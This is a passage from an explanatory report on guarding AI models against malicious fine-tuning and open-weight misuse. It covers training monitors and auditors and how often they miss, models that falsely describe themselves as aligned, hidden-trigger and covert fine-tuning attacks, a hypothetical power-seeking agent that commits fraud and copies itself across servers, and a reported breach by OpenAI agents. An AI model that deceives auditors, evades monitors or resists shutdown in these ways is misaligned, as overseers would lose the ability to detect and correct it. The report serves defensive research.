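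Another approach is to predict what a dataset will do to a model. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI auditor read part of each dataset and reported any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step scored how strongly and how broadly those patterns pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these scores with how often the same failure had followed earlier fine-tuning and how often the original model already showed it.

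The researchers tested this method on five models more capable than any they had used to build it. On a test set in which half of the cases went wrong, it predicted 69.7% correctly. Leading models that read some examples and guessed did about as well as chance, with 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.0% for Claude Fable 5. A forecast that is wrong three times in ten is too weak to justify rejecting a customer, but it could help a developer decide which jobs to examine more closely.

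Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data that had already passed OpenAI's filter. This reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions in most comparisons, but the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer conversations, the benefit was within the margin of error. The method also covers only failures defined in advance, so a developer worried about power-seeking would need past training runs that show what produces it.

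### Watching the model during training

If the purchasing job passes the filter, the developer can examine checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Training loss, the number engineers normally watch, is a poor warning sign. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, a monitor based on loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints, defined as those where the model gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

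The researchers built a much better monitor from seven activation directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction since training began. They then used a statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven changes.

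Tests of the monitor covered four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three datasets that it had not seen. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. But the monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the model crossed the 6% line, 16 at the checkpoint where the model crossed it and four afterwards. Its main advantage is that it takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint, so the developer can save the more demanding tests for the ones it flags.

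The monitor's accuracy also depends heavily on its calibration. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when the researchers applied it without adjustment to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and 16.4% after they recalibrated it on that model. It missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints when its calibration data included few runs that had gone wrong, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. The researchers did not test it against anyone deliberately hiding a change.

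It might miss the purchasing job for a different reason. Power-seeking is one of its seven inputs, but it predicts general misalignment. In the calibration runs, models typically became less harmless and less helpful as their power-seeking reading rose, so a job that raised only that reading would be unlike any run the monitor had learned from. A version that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as the full one. A developer worried about power-seeking should therefore set a separate alarm for the power-seeking reading and calibrate it on runs known to have strengthened the trait.

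Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that fine-tuning services give customers access to checkpoints and tools for monitoring alignment. This would help an honest customer stop training in time, but a malicious customer could use the same access to choose the most altered checkpoint. The developer would therefore still need to run its own checks.

The developer's own staff could also tamper with a model, and they might control the monitor. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside assessors should examine how a leading model was trained, including its checkpoints, training data and reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, which it says tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect. The same records could help expose tampering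 by an insider. Apollo plans to offer such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its argument is sound because a finished model may have learned to behave well in tests, while an earlier checkpoint may show what it was like before.

### Training methods that resist misalignment

A developer can also change the training itself so that a bad dataset does less damage. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this, using four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training.

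One defence charges the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × D

Here D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another defence adds an "evil" activation direction while the model trains. Because the added direction already produces the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. The developer stops adding the direction when training ends.

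The researchers' preferred defence mixes harmless examples into the customer's data. They selected these by comparing the loss of an aligned model with the average loss of several models they had deliberately misaligned:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / aligned loss

If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an example and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is 0.5. High-scoring examples are those that misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does, so training on them counteracts misalignment. The researchers left out refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent.

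The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-7B across the four datasets, with one training run for each:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Cost to useful learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | None |
| Penalty for changed predictions | 1.6% | The model could not learn arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| Penalty for changed internal activity | 18.8% | Little, but also no benefit |
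| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 0.8% | The model learned nothing from reward-based training in mathematics |
| Instructing the model to be evil during training | 11.5% | Little on the harmless tasks tested |
| Mixing in random harmless examples | 2.2% | Little on the harmless tasks tested |
| Mixing in selected harmless examples | 1.0% | Little on the harmless tasks tested |

How much these methods impair learning depends on the customer's task. The arithmetic test swapped the meanings of the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30% to 38% of these problems right, but with the penalty for changed predictions it got 1% or fewer. The penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it had probably seen little of. In the reward-based test, normal training raised accuracy in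 mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" direction added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell as low as 38%, depending on the direction's strength.

Mixing in selected examples looks like the best choice for a commercial service, because it needs only about 5% more data and leaves customers free to teach almost anything. But that freedom would probably also let the model in the purchasing job learn power-seeking from the customer's examples. After training on bad medical advice, a model with this defence still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, the same as a model without it. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, since a customer may have a good reason to teach a narrow behaviour that looks bad.

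### An AI auditor for finished models

Once training ends, the developer can compare the fine-tuned model with the original before letting the customer use it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this task to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, which could read the training data and question both models. The agent decided when to stop investigating, then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The developer chooses the score at which a job counts as malicious.

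The researchers tested the auditor on eight attacks from published research and five harmless jobs, all run on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For most of the attacks, OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in the training data. In one dataset where 1% of the examples were malicious, the filter flagged only harmless ones. The altered models also appeared fairly safe when the researchers asked them ordinary harmful questions, because many of the attacks work only when the user asks in a particular way.

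The auditor examined each job 20 times with each set of tools, more than 1,400 audits in all. With all the tools available, it detected 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once and often explained correctly how the attack worked. It did worst on an attack whose training data contained no hint of its purpose.

Its results changed greatly with the tools it had:

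| Tools | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test of 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
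| Training data, questions and a test the auditor can tailor | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Training data, questions and a summary of all the data | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Training data, questions, tailored test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data was the most useful single source because it helped the auditor decide what to ask the altered model. An auditor that could only question the model found almost nothing. The tailored test helped because the auditor could adapt the harmful requests to what it had noticed in the data.

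More tools did not always help. When the auditor had the tailored test and also received a summary of the data, its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 47.7% to 4.2%, then rose to 56.2% once it could run code. These large swings are a sign that the 1% figures rest on little data. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm. If two or three harmless audits receive very high scores, the developer has to raise the threshold and misses most of the attacks. At 5% false positives, where a few unusual scores matter less, the larger sets of tools all detected between 51% and 60% of attacks.

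Egler and colleagues also gave ten finished audits to another auditor, which could then investigate for itself. When the auditors could only inspect the training data and question the models, this method detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. Combining several audits is therefore probably a better use of money than giving one auditor more tools.

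A simple audit, in which the auditor could only read the training data and question the model, took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. It detected 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Auditing with the full set of tools costs more. A newer model would probably audit better than Claude Sonnet 4, but attackers can also use newer models.

For the purchasing job, the auditor's biggest limitation is that its tests measure whether a model will help with crimes such as phishing, which a power-seeking model may still refuse to do. To catch the purchasing assistant, the auditor would also need agent tasks in which the model could take extra access.

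### How often a flag would be right

Suppose that a service receives 10,000 jobs and 20 of them are malicious. If d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of flagged jobs that really are malicious is:

(20 × d) / (20 × d + 9,980 × f)

With a detection rate d of 56.2% and a false-positive rate f of 1%, the auditor catches about 11 of the 20 malicious jobs and wrongly flags about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in ten is right. The detector is as accurate as it was in the study, but harmless jobs outnumber malicious ones by about 500 to one, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

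These rates are still useful if a flag leads to a closer look rather than an automatic rejection. Staff could review the 111 or so flagged jobs by hand, and one in ten of those would be malicious, compared with one in 500 before the audit. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, both checks would flag about six malicious jobs and one harmless one. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because an unusual but honest job is likely to be flagged by both.

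The actual false positive rate could also be much higher than 1%. Even if all the audits were independent, one false alarm in 100 would be statistically consistent with a rate of around 5%. At that rate, the auditor would wrongly flag 499 harmless jobs for every 12 malicious ones it caught, and only about one flag in 43 would be right. The audits were also not fully independent, since they covered the same five jobs 20 times each. They measure how consistently the auditor judges those jobs, but give little evidence of how it would judge other customers' jobs.

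The five jobs were general instruction-following, helpful answers, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching. Egler and colleagues chose some of them because they were difficult, which may have made the auditor look worse than it would in practice. The auditor gave the protein job high scores because it classified the data as containing false medical information. Its suspicion of the Kashmiri model was partly justified, because that model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests after training.

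But real customers are much more varied than this. A security company may train a model on malicious software, a game studio may want a convincing villain, and a bank may send thousands of records full of abbreviations that no auditor understands. Any of these could raise the false positive rate.

The attacks may also be unrepresentative. All eight came from published research, and the auditor may have read about some of them during training. Egler and colleagues suggest this is why it gave some of its highest scores to a model with a hidden trigger. A real attacker could invent a new attack or include material meant to mislead the auditor. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. However, many real attackers would be less skilled than the researchers who designed these attacks, and a content filter might stop them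 before the audit began.

### Detectors published since

Several later detectors have better reported results, usually on easier problems. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared the internal activity of the original and altered models and filtered out changes that reflected only writing style. This method perfectly separated models whose training data contained 1% harmful medical advice from models trained on clean data. Tests of the models' answers found nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%.

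Parekh ran the main experiments on a model with only 0.5 billion weights, and the largest model tested had about 2 billion. The method worked well on three of the four models Parekh tested with 5% harmful data. Its alarm threshold allows a false positive rate of up to 2.5%. If 10,000 customers each ran one training job and 20 of those jobs were malicious, the method could raise about 250 false alarms. Even if it caught all 20 malicious jobs, only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

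Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for words that the altered model had become more likely to use, even in text unrelated to its training. For instance, a model trained on documents about baking may give the word "cake" a slightly higher probability everywhere. On models with many planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases without any targeted questions. It requires access to the model's next-word probabilities, but not to its internal activity.

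Kocher and colleagues also cite the argument that when researchers train a model on one narrow topic, it is unrealistically easy to detect, because the training leaves such a strong trace. This argument affects most research on the subject. A real customer's data is likely to include plenty of ordinary text, which weakens the trace. *Diff Mining* still beat an earlier method when up to two-thirds of the data was ordinary text.

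Comparing two models can also turn up the wrong difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes two methods that detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model had begun giving harmful advice. Both missed that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. They found instead that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect of the training. A slight increase in power-seeking could go undetected in the same way.

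*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audited more than 200 models for biased content planted through poisoned training data. Its method first works out which kind of task has changed most, then looks for words the altered model uses unusually often. It repeatedly raised false alarms about one of 30 clean models in one test and one of 48 in another. In both cases, it flagged words the model had learned from legitimate training. A developer who knows what the customer asked for can rule out some of these mistakes, but the customer may have lied about it.

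All of these methods are better at finding changes than at judging whether they are malicious, because every fine-tuning job is supposed to change the model. The developer of the purchasing assistant would expect it to talk more about suppliers and budgets, but would have to decide whether a greater focus on permissions was part of the job.

### Asking the model about itself

Monitoring would be much simpler if developers could detect tampering by asking a model about itself. In February 2026, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff reported in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* that this sometimes works. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then asked the models whether they were, for example, good or evil, honest or dishonest, and trusted or feared. On a scale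 where 1 is fully misaligned, the original models rated themselves 0.04 on average and the altered ones 0.53. Some altered models also expressed an interest in power when asked about their goals.

The researchers then retrained the altered models on correct answers or secure code, and the average self-rating fell to 0.19. Across all 15 versions of the models, self-ratings correlated with measured harmfulness (0.79). But the self-ratings recovered faster than the behaviour. After retraining, the trivia models rated themselves only 0.14, although their harmfulness score, based on the worst of ten answers to each question, was still 0.43. A developer who relied on self-report would have greatly overestimated how well the retraining had worked.

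Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a more serious failure. They fine-tuned six versions of a Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad data, then described an aligned AI and a misaligned AI to each version and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the aligned AI every time. Yet when asked each question ten times, these three gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

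Even so, the three models that claimed to be aligned rated themselves differently from the original model. On a scale like the one in the GPT-4.1 study, their scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 before training. A developer who compared ratings from before and after fine-tuning would have noticed this change, which did not show up when the models simply chose between two descriptions.

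The owners of these models were not trying to hide anything, but a malicious customer could train a model to describe itself as harmless. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome such concealment with an add-on that makes an altered model describe what it has learned. They created hundreds of models with known behaviours, trained the add-on to make each model report its own, and then attached it to models that were not used in its training.

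The add-on produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of 56 models that other researchers had trained not to confess. On nine models altered by covert attacks, similar to some of those used to test the AI auditor, it identified the hidden behaviour 57.8% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the auditor's 56.2%, because Shenoy and colleagues counted a success if any of five guesses was right, and their test included no harmless models, so it gives no false positive rate.

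A different test suggests that false alarms could be a problem. With the add-on attached, two models that had learned to underperform on purpose reported some form of this in 33% of their answers, but models that had not learned it also reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

Self-report is cheap enough to be worth including in the developer's checks, as long as a reassuring answer counts for almost nothing.

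### Why computing thresholds miss fine-tuning

All of these checks work only if the customer uses the developer's service. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on rented machines, where nobody inspects the data or the result. Governments could try to detect such training by how much computing it uses, as they do with the largest models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

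Fine-tuning uses far less. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

For a model with 70 billion weights and a dataset of 10 million tokens, this gives:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

The result is less than one two-millionth of the EU threshold. The same model would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens to reach it. An AI chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in about three hours, although one chip may not have enough memory for a model of this size. Training with rewards needs more computation because the model has to produce many attempts to learn from, but even a job a thousand times larger would use less than 1/2,000 of the threshold amount.

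The threshold still serves its original purpose when it misses such jobs, because it was meant to identify models that may be capable enough to cause serious harm. The amount of computing used in training is a reasonable, if rough, guide to a model's capability, but a very poor guide to its disposition.

Lowering the threshold to catch the purchasing job would not help much, because it would also cover a huge number of ordinary jobs, and a monitor couldn't tell them apart by the amount of computing they use. Two customers who train the same model on the same number of tokens use the same number of operations, whether the examples teach it to file invoices or to gather power. A cloud company could check its customers' identities, but it would not know what they were training models to do. Even the lowest threshold would miss steering, since it involves no training.

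A more promising rule would apply the threshold to the original model instead of the size of the alteration. Anyone who offered to fine-tune a model above the threshold for others would have to screen the data, monitor the training and test the result, however small the job. Developers and cloud companies that run fine-tuning services could comply, and the low cost of a simple audit suggests they could afford it. The rule would be much harder to enforce against someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own machines.

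## What can be done once the weights are out

Once a model's weights are out, the developer cannot see what people do with them or withdraw them. Any steps it takes to make the model less useful for misuse must come before publication. After that, stopping a hostile agent falls to the people whose servers, accounts and networks the agent uses.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model is unlikely to be much help with a subject it never learned, so a developer can remove text about, for example, making pathogens from the training data before pre-training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biological hazards. The filtered model resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training on the missing subject, more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods of suppressing knowledge after pre-training.

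The researchers themselves ask whether this is enough. Their model had 6.9 billion weights, so at six operations for each weight and token, the retraining took about:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish that in under nine hours, so the computing is a small obstacle. Collecting 300 million tokens (more than 200 million words) of suitable text and knowing which of it was correct would be much harder. Filtering should hold back amateurs far better than it holds back a group with its own biologists.

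A user can also get round the filtering without any training, by giving the model the missing information in documents or through a search tool. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point this out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

Filtering works best when the dangerous subject is easy to separate from everything else. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models, which had 35 million to 3 billion weights, became worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the drop was greater in larger models.

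Hacking is harder to separate because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot AI tried to separate the two when it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during development although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reward-based training. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

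Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released version on 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. About five-sixths of the improvement over K3 remained after the removal.

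This is only a partial test of filtering, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Kimi's announcement. Moonshot couldn't remove what K3 had learned in pre-training. But a developer that filtered from the start would face the same difficulty, since a model that can repair a program has also learned a good deal about how to break it.

### Why a model that knows less can still seek power

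Even perfect filtering would leave a model with most of what a power-seeking agent needs, because these are ordinary office skills that no developer can remove from a model it hopes to sell. Filtering limits what an altered model can do but does not correct its disposition. That limit matters a great deal for pathogens and somewhat for an agent that has to fight off defenders.

A developer might try to fix that too by filling the training data with good examples. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the material about AI in the training data. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed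 AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI keep or gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. The model that had read ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI cut this to 31%, and adding favourable accounts cut it to 9%. Many of those accounts described situations like the ones in the test, but the improvement was just as clear on questions the researchers had written no documents for, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the benefit remained after ordinary safety training.

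Tice and colleagues conclude that the favourable accounts gave no "meaningful resistance" to harmful fine-tuning. They trained all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and every model became broadly misaligned. None did consistently better than the others. After the financial training, the model trained on those accounts produced a response calling for a would-be ruler of the world to impose "absolute censorship".

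The model trained on almost no text about AI provides the stronger evidence. The harmful training still made it misbehave, which suggests that a model does not need to learn about misbehaving machines before it can become one. These were small models answering short questions, and the harmful training did not target power-seeking. Still, a misuser who did target it would have an easier task than the researchers, who needed examples of sports advice to change the models' answers about world government.

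The effect of the favourable accounts did last when the researchers trained the models further on harmless material. The accounts may therefore be worth including to protect honest users, who can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

### Training that resists later alteration

Other researchers try to make good behaviour itself hard to train away. One method rehearses the attack. The developer copies the model, gives the copy k steps of harmful training, measures how harmful it has become, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage:

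total loss = ordinary loss + λ × H(wₖ)

Here wₖ stands for the copy's weights after k steps, H measures harmfulness and λ sets how much the developer cares about it. The formula doesn't account for anything after step k. The developer has to run the simulated attack repeatedly during training, which keeps k small, while a real attacker only has to run the attack once and can continue for as many steps as it takes.

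In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 recent defences against harmful training and found that all of them assumed a limited attacker. They tested six of these defences on four open-weight models by continuing the same harmful training for three passes through the data. The resistance faded in most cases, and they advise against treating any current defence as durable.

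According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. *TamperBench* is a set of nine standard attacks, tested on 21 open-weight models, that lets developers compare defences on equal terms.

Methods that make a model "unlearn" a dangerous subject have a similar record. Tse and colleagues cite work showing that these methods often hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers recovered it by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

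Another approach is to lock part of the model. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), the developer leaves most weights open to training but freezes or encrypts a small part that matters for safety. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the locked part, because doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That assumption is reasonable for casual attackers, but a group that intends to build a lasting power-seeking agent has already accepted that its project will take even more.

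Most of these defences are also designed to preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests rather than to prevent increases in power-seeking. Li and Kasneci's steering experiments suggest that a model's interest in power can increase while its refusals stay intact.

### Testing the worst altered version

Since safeguards may not last, a developer should know before releasing a model what it could do without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using web browsing for biology and practice challenges for hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both subjects. In biology, it might have added slightly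 to what other open models already offered. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release the model.

The test was good for its purpose, but such testing is uncommon, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who wrote up the priorities agreed in Singapore. They also say that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. OpenAI's researchers may have underestimated it, because a later attacker could be better at altering the model than they were.

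Tests of a model as its developer released it can only give a minimum estimate of what it can do. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that American and British agencies tested Kimi K3 before its release and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. K3 failed all 41 tasks that involved flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models solved 20 on average. Within three months, Moonshot had trained the same base model into the much stronger K3.1 Pro. K3's scores in July were clearly not the most that anyone could get out of its weights, though few misusers have Moonshot's resources.

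Tse and colleagues want developers to test a range of possible altered versions of a model and to set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red one.

The framework leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That may be right about accidents, but it is a poor reason to ignore people who want to cause a loss of control, since the same document explains how they could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the result. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in how strict such a framework is.

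A worst-case test for power-seeking would follow OpenAI's pattern. Inside a sealed network, the developer would train a copy of the model to gather resources and resist shutdown, give it simulated money and servers, and have a security team try to remove it. The developer would compare how long the copy lasted with how long altered copies of models that anyone can already download lasted. It would have to guard the copy more carefully than the model it planned to publish, and destroy the copy after the test.

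### Whether to publish at all

Open weights make much independent research possible, including the studies by Tice and colleagues and by Zloczower and colleagues. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour, hospitals can keep sensitive records on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model not intended for them. Open weights also spread power, which partly addresses the worry that a few companies and officials will decide who may use AI.

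Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

The main argument against publishing weights is that publication is permanent. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can offer a corrected version, but anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one. Publication also makes the model available to every kind of user at once, including unskilled people who can download a version that someone else has altered.

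People on both sides have commercial interests. In August 2026, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that his warning came weeks after OpenAI's own agents had breached Hugging Face, and that early tests of other open models suggest the threat may be overstated. Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks while approved security firms tested the model.

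Many developers now ask only whether a model would add to the danger from models already available. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard does limit releases, but the limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. Small increases also compound. If each of ten releases is 10% more dangerous than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts that it is not enough to show that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier, and proposes widening access in stages as evidence comes in.

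The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that once models can significantly help amateurs do grave harm, publishing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, though this figure is a personal guess. But it predicts that most deaths from AI will come later, from systems powerful enough to take over, and argues that open weights could reduce that larger risk by speeding up safety research and raising public awareness. This argument is reasonable as long as open models are too weak to take part in a takeover themselves. Once an open model can keep itself running against determined opposition, the research benefit has to outweigh the chance that somebody trains it to do so.

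No current method can stop people from changing a model's disposition once its weights are published. A developer deciding whether to publish them should therefore assume that someone will eventually make the model seek power, and base the decision on what it could then achieve.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

Suppose the misuse group has done this, and its agent is renting servers, earning money by fraud and copying itself. If the agent used a closed model, the developer could cut it off. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Nobody has that position with an open model, so several organisations have to act, each with a partial view:

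| Who | What they can do | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and hosting companies | Suspend the agent's servers and preserve their contents | Copies on private machines or with other companies |
| Payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges | Freeze its accounts, and trace whom it has paid | Money in wallets whose keys the agent holds |
| Sites that distribute models | Remove the altered weights and ban whoever uploaded them | Copies that people have already downloaded |
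| Network operators | Block the addresses that its copies use to communicate | Copies that change address or work offline |
| Police | Arrest the group, seize its machines and compel companies to help | Copies in countries that won't cooperate |

The cloud company hosting the agent will usually be the first to have both the evidence and the power to act. If the agent is attacking a hospital, the company should cut it off immediately. Otherwise it may be better to isolate one server quietly and search it for passwords, payment records and the addresses of other copies. Payment firms can use those records to find more servers. The companies and the police can then freeze the money and suspend all the known copies at the same moment, so that no copy has time to react to the loss of another. Network operators can block any remaining copies, and model-sharing sites can remove the altered weights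 to slow the next attempt.

Shutting down the copies one at a time would probably fail. Even a coordinated operation can miss some. If the agent has 50 copies and responders have a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest, the chance of stopping them all is:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

If defenders have an independent 99% chance of removing each of 50 copies, their chance of removing all of them is only about 60%. If one copy survives and the number doubles every week, there will be 64 copies after six weeks. Police have had this problem with ordinary criminal software. In January 2021, authorities in several countries jointly took over the servers behind Emotet, a large network of infected computers, and by that November criminals were rebuilding it.

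The copies' chances of surviving are not really independent. If fifty copies all rent from one company, that company can shut them all down at once, but if it refuses to cooperate, all fifty may survive. Large models are easier for defenders to stop because few places have enough spare chips to run them. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so a running copy needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable. A copy of the weights can be dangerous even when it isn't running. As Forkast notes, people can store copies on machines with no network connection, where even shutting down the internet would not affect them.

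Much of what can be done depends on preparation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025), written for officials who have to prepare, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to end. Strict loss of control is permanent, and the playbook uses the term only for outcomes such as human extinction. An agent with 50 copies on rented servers would be a case of one of the first two, depending on the damage, and the purpose of a fast response is to stop the loss of control from becoming permanent.

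Because researchers understand models' capabilities and propensities poorly, the playbook concentrates on where an AI works, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do, all of which people can set from outside the model. It advises giving a system only the permissions its task requires. A malicious actor will ignore this advice for their own agent, but a bank or power company can still apply it to any outside agent that requests access. The playbook also calls for emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

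Stix and colleagues expect either misalignment or a malfunction to trigger a loss of control. A 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness, which they cite, defines loss of control by its "unintended" consequences. Neither description fits a group that releases an agent on purpose. An emergency plan should not depend on whether the release was deliberate, because the cloud company that finds the agent won't know what its makers intended. Intent does matter to the police, since a group that wanted the escape may start another.

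Companies that host open models for customers could find such agents sooner. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, wants these companies to set up teams to track abuse, as leading AI companies have. His company sells safety services to AI developers, so he would gain from this, but he acknowledges that it would not stop anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

### Who must report, and whom the criminal law would reach

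California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could have a model's weights stolen and have no duty under this provision to report it.

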